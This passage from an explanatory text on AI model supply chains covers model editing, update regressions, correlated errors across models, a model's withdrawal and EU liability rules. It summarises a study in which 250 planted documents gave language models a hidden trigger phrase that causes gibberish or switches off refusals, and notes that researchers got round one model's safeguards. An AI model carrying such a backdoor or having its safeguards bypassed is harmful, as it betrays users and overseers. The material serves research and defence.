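An output filter, one of the checks a harness can make, is less useful when the fault it looks for is rare. WildGuard, a classifier that Canesse and colleagues used to sort replies, was right 92.6% of the time in their human check. Suppose a filter is that accurate on both harmful and harmless replies, and 10 of the shop's 1,000 daily replies are harmful. It would block about nine of the harmful replies and 73 harmless ones. Ordinary replies about kettles are probably easier to classify than those in the test, but false alarms will still outnumber correct ones if the fault is rare enough.

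Fine-tuning can cover wordings that no rule anticipated, because the model generalises from the examples. Generalisation is also why the goblins appeared outside the Nerdy personality. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Direct editing tries to avoid this by changing one fact at a time. Many editors treat a matrix of weights *W* as a memory. A vector *k*, which represents the subject of a question, goes in, and a vector *v* = *Wk*, which leads to the answer, comes out. To replace *v* with *v*′, the smallest change to the matrix is

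Δ = (*v*′ − *v*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

For another subject with vector *j*, the output then shifts by (*v*′ − *v*)(*k*ᵀ*j*)/(*k*ᵀ*k*). If *j* and *k* have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, the other subject's output shifts by 30% of the correction. Practical editing methods reduce this shift by penalising changes to a sample of existing facts, but the sample can't contain every fact stored in the model.

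Early tests of model editing reported success rates of around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of only 38.5% for six methods used to correct questions a Llama 2 model had got wrong. The older tests had fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer, so a model could pass even if it would have added something false when writing on its own. The best method on this model, a form of fine-tuning, succeeded 61.1% of the time. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success was about 10%.

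How many edits a model can withstand depends on the editing method. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME, a method designed for single facts, had lost its earlier edits and damaged unrelated answers by the 25th edit. MEMIT, designed for mass editing, did neither in the same test. In the longer tests in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), MEMIT failed too, after about 2,000 edits.

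MEMIT's updates don't take earlier edits into account, so the total change to the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. Liu and colleagues derived a rule that gives the same weights as making all the edits at once, apart from rounding errors. This approach still worked after 10,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested another editor with up to two million edits.

A model that survives many edits may still be damaged elsewhere. *HoReN* (2026) measured how well models edited with UltraEdit preserved unrelated answers, and the score fell from 0.69 after 100 edits to 0.54 after 1,000. Edits may also fail to update related facts, as in tests described in the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). If the shop edited its model to change the return period from 30 days to 14, the assistant might state the new limit and still accept a kettle bought 20 days ago.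 For a fact like this, it is safer to change the policy document that the harness retrieves.

### Training a new version to keep old successes

A provider can also try to prevent regressions while training the new version. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used the term "negative flip" for an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that are negative flips. Some later papers divide instead by the number of items the old model got right. If the old model answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one fails 40 of those, the rate is 4% by the original definition and 5% by the later one. Using the later definition, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found a rate of 5.7% when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1.

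*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reduces negative flips with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model. The method first fine-tunes an adapter for the new base model in the usual way, then trains it further on the same task. When the adapted model's top choice for a token is right, this second round pulls its probabilities towards those it gave after the first round, and when the choice is wrong, towards those of the old version, which may have been right.

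On HellaSwag, a test of language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but 10.3% of items flipped from right to wrong. The compatible adapter cut these negative flips to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Total errors fell by 24% and negative flips by about 40%, so higher accuracy explains only part of the drop in flips. The adapter helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, negative flips on the same test fell by only 5%, and between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2 they rose slightly.

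The method needs both models' probabilities for every token, which customers of hosted models usually can't get. Echterhoff and colleagues also left out updates that change the model's vocabulary. A provider has the necessary access, but it can't preserve every old answer and would have to choose which customers' tasks to train on.

*Beyond Learning* (2026) explores transplanting inner parts of a model to restore a lost skill without retraining. The method assumes that the skill is concentrated in a few layers, which entanglement gives some reason to doubt.

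A developer who can still run both versions of a model could send the riskiest requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with 10% of requests on small open-weight models. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions, but comparisons between the two versions helped more often for code. Of the three updates they discuss in detail, only one gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of the test's 164 programming problems. In the other two, going back to the old model also lost some of the new model's correct answers, which offset most or all of the benefit.

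### What happens to fine-tuned copies

When a provider corrects a fault in a base model, the existing fine-tuned copies still have it. Ran and colleagues compare this to copied code, where a programmer fixes a bug in one place but it remains in the other copies. With models, however, applying the same fix to each copy may not work.

Suppose a base model overestimates delivery times by two days, and a shop has fine-tuned an adapter that subtracts two. If the provider corrects the base model and the shop attaches its old adapter, the estimates will be two days too short. Sculley and colleagues warned about such chains of corrections. The shop has to train a new adapter on the corrected base, so it needs to have kept its training data, settings and tests. Anyone who fine-tuned the shop's copy then has to do the same.

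The provider may not know who these people are. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model in the description that accompanies the weights, and the site uses these entries to show which models were derived from which. But uploaders can leave the entry out, and private copies never appear. Sculley and colleagues used the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, and unrecorded copies cause much the same problem.

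Even a complete record of which models a model's weights came from would miss faults passed on through training data. Arif and colleagues' patch is trained on another model's replies, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. A useful record would therefore also list any models that generated training data.

### What supply-chain records can reveal

A bill of materials lists the parts of a product with their versions and suppliers. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats widely used for software, can also describe models and datasets. If a base model turns out to be faulty, a company that has these lists can search them for every product that contains it. But a list includes only what its author knew and chose to declare, and nobody can tell from a dataset's name what the model learned from it.

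A digital signature lets people detect whether a model's weights file was swapped or altered after the publisher signed it. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the file against the signed fingerprint. A valid signature doesn't mean the training was sound, because a publisher who unknowingly trained on harmful data would sign those weights too. Customers of a hosted model can't make the check because they never receive the file.

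Some providers publish summaries of their training data, in some places because the law requires it. A developer can learn from a summary that a model was trained mainly on English web pages, for example, or that its training data included a particular public dataset. Summaries are too coarse to reveal a small number of harmful documents.

Poisoning a model means planting documents in its training data to teach it unwanted behaviour, and a small number of documents may be enough. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 models with 600 million to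 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish when a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents were about the same length, roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one. Ordinary regression tests would probably also miss the fault, since the model behaves normally unless the phrase appears.

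The figure of 250 may not hold for the largest models or for subtler faults, because 13 billion parameters is small by current standards and the planted behaviour was simple. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar attack. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage, including in tests where the trigger phrase switched off a model's refusals.

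A model file can also contain malicious code that runs when somebody loads it. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner had not flagged. The files used pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial than a real attack, and Hugging Face removed them. Developers can avoid this danger by accepting weights only in a format that holds no executable instructions, such as safetensors.

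## Many products on one model: shared errors and loss of supply

A fault in a shared model can affect many products at once, and so can an order or outage that takes the model offline. Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. A monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual happens.

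### How a better tool can leave all its users worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Every candidate has a true value, which the firms can't observe. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

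Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. A firm's own evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Suppose also that rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor (0.50 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm). The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

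| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluators | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Each then ends up with 2.236, less than the 2.241 it would have had if both had kept their own evaluators.

The loss falls on the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking, it would often get that ranking's first choice, who is a better candidate on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions, there is always some slightly better algorithm that produces this trap.

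In this example the loss is only about a quarter of one percent, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but does not settle whether the same holds in other kinds of market. The trap also requires users to compete for the same limited thing, such as workers. Two shops that answer their own customers' questions about returns don't compete in this way, so both gain from a better model.

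### Measuring how often models fail together

*Picking on the Same Person* considers the harm to the people whom the models judge. If all employers screen applications with similar software, they may all reject the same applicant. The paper calls this outcome homogenisation, and measures it by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate to expect if the models failed independently:

*H* = P(all *k* models fail on the same person) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

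Here *f*₁ is the failure rate of the first model, and so on. A value of 1 means the models fail together as often as expected by chance, and a higher value means they do so more often.

Suppose two models each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If both have the same error rate *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the joint rate is

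*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.6, the joint failure rate is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%, and *H* is 6.4. The highest possible *H* rises as the error rate falls, from 2 for models that err half the time to 100 for models that err on 1% of cases, so *H* is hard to interpret without the joint failure rate.

To test whether shared training data raises *H*, the researchers trained small models on German credit records and US census data. The models in each group had different tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job or has health insurance. Models trained on exactly the same people generally failed together more often than models trained on different people from the same source. Error rates were almost identical in the two cases, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

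Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on shared errors, at least in the much smaller models of 2022. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the photographs. Among the models built on CLIP, those that kept its weights unchanged failed together more often than fine-tuned ones.

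*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when a developer can reduce joint failures without collecting more data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group of reliable borrowers, and the training data has 1,000 records. The chance that the data contains nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it contains nobody from the group, every model trained on it may reject these borrowers, and retraining on the same data won't help. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. But if a model's errors come from random choices during training, training several models on the same data can make joint failures much less common.

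### What shared errors do to checks and votes

Suppose the shop asks two models whether a customer can return a kettle, and refers the question to staff if the models disagree. Each model is wrong 10% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so the customer gets a wrong answer | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Models disagree, so staff decide | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| Share of the first model's errors that the check catches | 90% | 36% |
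| Share of automatic answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |

When errors are correlated, staff get fewer questions, so the check may seem to work better even though it misses far more mistakes. The same 36% limits a backup that takes over when the first model gets a question wrong.

A majority vote has the same weakness. If three such models erred independently, at least two would be wrong on 2.8% of questions. If the errors of each pair had a correlation of 0.6, the figure would be at least 6.4%.

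In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors are probably not the only reason the vote missed correct answers, because a majority vote counts a weak model's answer as much as the best model's.

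Redundancy can still make software more reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, voted on each result. Voting cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models also improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

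Choosing models for their differences helps a little more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other groups of equally capable models. Majority votes in the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard test where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions unanswered.

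### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on a much larger scale. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face data, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%. On Helm it was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

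On the Hugging Face data, this rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same basic design. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who picks the two best models on a leaderboard may therefore get less diversity than expected, even if the models come from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

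Shared errors also distort grading when the grader has no answer key. Kim and colleagues had some of the models judge others by counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. They overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and this overrating was often strongest for models from the same company as the judge. If the shop grades its assistant with a model from the same provider, the score may be too high.

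The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 models scored 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some rejected applicants were poor candidates, so these figures include correct rejections as well as errors.

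Sharing a model looked better for applicants in a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person and each applicant could take one job. About the same number of people get jobs in such a market however the firms choose. But when the firms shared a model, successful applicants got jobs they liked more, because they tended to have several offers to choose from. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model.

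Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest model from each company. These models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lack of diversity.

Distillation (training one model on another's replies) can increase the overlap. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that models distilled from a common teacher shared more weaknesses than their parent models did. A developer who buys models from several companies may therefore get little protection if those models learned from the same teacher.

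### How much agreement is too much

Kim and colleagues compared agreement with what random choice would produce, but two unrelated models may both choose the same wrong answer because it seems plausible. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* how much the result depends on this baseline. Their criticism applies partly to their own earlier work, since Nikhil Garg co-wrote Kim's study and Manish Raghavan helped develop the hiring model.

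Suppose two models never err on 84.4% of questions, but each errs on 64% of the remaining 15.6%. Each then errs on 10% of all questions. If their errors on the hard questions are independent, both err on 0.156 × 0.64² = 6.4% of all questions. An error correlation of 0.6 gives the same joint failure rate, but here the correlation arises only because some questions are hard.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed a formula from educational testing. The probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

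Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how well the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Adding difficulty to the baseline removed much of the excess agreement on both leaderboards and turned some of it slightly negative.

But the formula has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model gets a question wrong because of a shared flaw, it counts that question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, and their estimate of it rose as they added more varied models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

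In the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters, which matched the models' origins better than any specialisation by subject. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture among these models but that the Helm data are inconclusive. They advise researchers to justify their choice of models and baseline, and to check whether other reasonable choices lead to the same conclusion.

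The shop can measure the joint failure rate without settling this dispute. If both models err on the same 6.4% of questions, its check misses 64% of the first model's errors, whatever the cause. The cause matters for choosing a remedy. A model with different training may catch errors that come from shared data, but if the returns policy is ambiguous, every model may make errors until somebody rewrites the policy.

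The choice of baseline matters even more in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The outcome is the same for every model, so it creates a correlation by itself. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers at random between 0 and 1, and half of the questions turn out "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the errors is

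(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

This is within the range Spiro found, even though the two forecasters have nothing in common. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to Metaculus's human forecasters, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

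### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Products that share a model can also lose it at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government issued the company an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Developers who had expected at least 60 days' notice before a model was retired received no notice.

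Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the background to the controls. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic then tested several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. It planned to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as soon as possible.

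The order covered only these two models, so products able to use another could easily keep working. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, on 12 June, but kept every other Claude model available, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (GitHub, 2026). Programmers could switch to one of these, though they lost the newer model's abilities.

The withdrawal was a fairly mild test of how well products cope with losing a model. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so most developers could return to whatever they had used the week before. A sudden order against a model that products had used for a year would probably cause much more trouble. Mythos 5 was harder for its partners to replace, since Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

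Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. A developer who had tested a product on 10 June therefore needed to test it again in July, including cases where Opus 4.8 answers. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, likewise warned companies not to expect a simple return to normal.

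### Gateways and spare models

Most interruptions are shorter and have more ordinary causes. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes one on 16 July, when trouble at an outside provider caused errors in Copilot for about four and a half hours. On average 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 31%. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or by selecting "Auto", which lets Copilot pick one.

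A product can switch models automatically if it sends its requests through a gateway, a program that accepts requests in one format and can pass each one to any of several hosts. If a host returns an error or takes too long, the gateway can try again or send the request to the next model on a list.

Suppose two hosts are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If the outages have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because both hosts use the same data centre, they will both be down for about 53 hours. The developer should therefore find out where each model runs as well as which company sells it.

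The gateway can fail too. If it is down 0.1% of the time, it adds almost nine hours of downtime a year, ten times as much as two independent hosts failing together. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) describes such a failure on 17 June, when a faulty configuration change made most of Copilot's frontier models unavailable for a little over an hour, until GitHub reversed it. Users could still work with the remaining models.

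The best spare model for an outage may be a poor choice for checking answers. During an outage, the shop needs one that behaves as much like the usual model as possible, so that its prompts and parser still work. An older model from the same provider is often the easiest choice. A model used to check answers should make different mistakes. A spare from another company also protects against an outage or order that affects all of the first provider's models, but it usually takes more work to fit into the product.

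### Why a new model name is not a full replacement

With a gateway, a developer can often change models by editing one line of code. But the model is replaceable only if the product still works after the change, and several parts of the product may depend on the old model.

| Part of the product | What can go wrong with another model |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording tuned to the old model may work less well |
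| Reply format | The parser may reject small differences in formatting |
| Tools | The model may choose a different tool or fill in its fields differently |
| Settings | The new host may reject a setting such as temperature |
| Conversation history | A long conversation may not fit into a smaller context window |
| Fine-tuning | An adapter works only with the base model it was made for |

Terms of service can differ too. GitHub notes that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, requires data retention so that Anthropic can run its safety classifiers. A company that promises customers not to store their conversations might be unable to use such a model as a backup, even if its answers are good enough.

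An embedding model is especially hard to replace quickly. Vectors from two embedding models are usually not comparable, so the shop would have to convert all its documents again with the new model before it could search them by vector. It could keep a second set of vectors from another model ready, or use keyword search until the new set is complete.

The shop should therefore prepare its spare model in advance. It can write a separate prompt for the spare, put that model through the same release tests as the main one, and send it a small share of live conversations. If the spare handles refunds worse than the main model, the shop can let it answer questions and leave refunds to staff.

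Switching models in the middle of a task can repeat actions already taken. If the model becomes unavailable just after the assistant pays a refund, the spare model might restart the task and pay again unless the harness checks the order database first. The shop also needs to know how many requests the spare's host will accept, because other companies that have lost the same model may switch to that host too.

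A developer can also run an open-weight model on its own computers as the spare, though a government could still forbid its use. If the model is only for emergencies, the computers sit idle, but a developer who waits for an outage to rent computers may find none available. The shop could instead use a small open-weight model every day for simple questions, such as when a parcel will arrive. This would keep the computers in use, and staff would already know which other questions the model can handle if the main one disappears.

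## Who is legally responsible for a faulty model

Suppose a customer asks the online shop's assistant whether an electric kettle with a cracked base is safe to use until the replacement arrives. The assistant says yes, and the customer gets a severe electric shock. Four parties had some part in this.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model did in general tests, but nothing about this shop | Trained the model to be more careful about damaged appliances |
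| Host | Which software and settings produced the reply | Found any serving fault that caused the error |
| Product developer (the shop) | What it sells, what its prompt contains and how the assistant did in its own tests | Sent safety questions to staff |
| User | That the kettle was cracked | Stopped using it |

The cause of the injury determines who should have prevented it, but the customer may never learn the cause. If the shop's prompt told the assistant to discourage returns, the shop is largely to blame. If the model gives the same advice regardless of the prompt, the provider is best placed to correct it, though the shop could still have blocked the answer.

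### The EU's new rules on defective products

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the customer has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the Directive, a product is any movable thing, now expressly including software, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. A component is any item or related digital service, "whether tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it. This is much looser than Szyperski's definition, since a legal component doesn't need a contract or a stated interface. A hosted model that answers the assistant's requests probably qualifies as a component, although the Directive mentions only AI systems, not AI models.

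The shop counts as the assistant's manufacturer because it developed the assistant, and would also count if it had put its own name on an assistant developed by someone else. As manufacturer, it is liable for defective components that it chose to build in. The model provider is also liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. The customer can claim the full amount from either, and whoever pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. If the provider is outside the EU, the customer can also claim from the provider's importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

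A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can therefore find a model defective even if nobody specified its correct outputs. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough to make an unsafe assistant safe.

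The provider is not liable if the defect came from the shop's design or instructions, such as a prompt that discourages returns. It is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. A provider might use this defence for a hidden fault, such as one caused by the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted, but could hardly use it for models' well-known tendency to give wrong answers.

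Manufacturers of ordinary goods can also argue that the defect appeared after the sale. A software manufacturer loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to send updates, so a provider that replaces a hosted model remains responsible for the new behaviour. If an update substantially changes the product, it legally counts as a new product and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. Releasing a better model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

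The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so a customer wrongly denied a refund has no claim under it, and neither does a job applicant unfairly rejected by several employers' models. Only individuals can claim, so businesses that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 couldn't have used such rules to recover lost sales. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points to the same gap for agents that handle money. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the Directive wouldn't change that. Other laws, such as contract and data protection law, may still help in these cases.

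### How an injured customer can prove a defect

The customer has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the shop or the provider to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If a defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

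Another rule could matter more for models. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. The defendant can challenge any of these presumptions.

The shop's logs would be the most useful evidence, because asking the model again may produce a different answer. The logs would show whether the dangerous sentence came from the model or from a document the harness retrieved. A shop that can't reconstruct what its assistant wrote will have trouble defending itself or shifting the cost to the provider.

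### What European courts still have to decide

The Directive treats software as a product, but not information. In 2021, in *VI v KRONE-Verlag*, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours rather than minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that an assistant's answer is also information. The customer's better argument is that the software generated the answer, so the defect lies in how the software works. The Directive's new text supports this view by including AI systems, but no court has yet applied it to a chatbot's advice.

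It is also unclear how safe a model must be. A kettle that gave a shock once in 10,000 uses would plainly be defective, but a human adviser who was wrong that rarely would be very good. Courts will have to decide whether to judge an AI assistant by the standard for a kettle or the standard for a human adviser.

Fine-tuning also complicates liability. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control legally becomes its manufacturer, but can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part the modification didn't affect. This is harder to prove for a model than for a machine with a new motor, because fine-tuning can change behaviour on inputs unlike the training examples. If the fine-tuning runs on the provider's own service, the provider has arguably consented to the change and may remain liable as well.

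If the shop uses an open-weight model, it may be the only party liable. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but not a company that builds it into a commercial product. For example, if a university publishes a model for free and the shop uses it, the customer can claim from the shop but not from the university. A company that gives weights away to attract paying customers is harder to classify.

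The rules also depend on national law, because a directive normally binds governments, not companies. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws. Austria looked set to miss it, as Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until a country's new law takes effect, an injured customer may have to rely on older national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

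The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to make claims based on carelessness easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain. Lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules. One Green MEP argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

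### What the AI Act requires along the chain

The EU's AI Act sets out what companies must do before anyone is hurt. Under the Act, the maker of either an AI system or a model is a "provider", so the shop is the provider of its assistant.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give information to anyone who plans to build a system on them. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it can be built into, the acceptable-use policy, the release date and how the model interacts with other software. The documentation should also let developers understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

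The provider must record its evaluation results for regulators who ask for them, but Annex XII doesn't expressly require it to give those results to developers. Even if it did, the shop couldn't learn from general test scores how the model handles questions about cracked kettles.

Stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers. The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that ranked applicants for the shop's warehouse jobs would be. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a company can also take on a provider's duties by putting its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

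The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) strengthened the duties between these companies in Article 25. When another company takes over as provider of a system, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. The amendment extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models, and the exemption for open-source suppliers doesn't cover general-purpose models. Breaking either rule can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*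 (2026), a law firm's note, these changes first appeared in the final negotiations.

The same regulation postponed the duties.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Information for developers who build on a model (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement against model providers by the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
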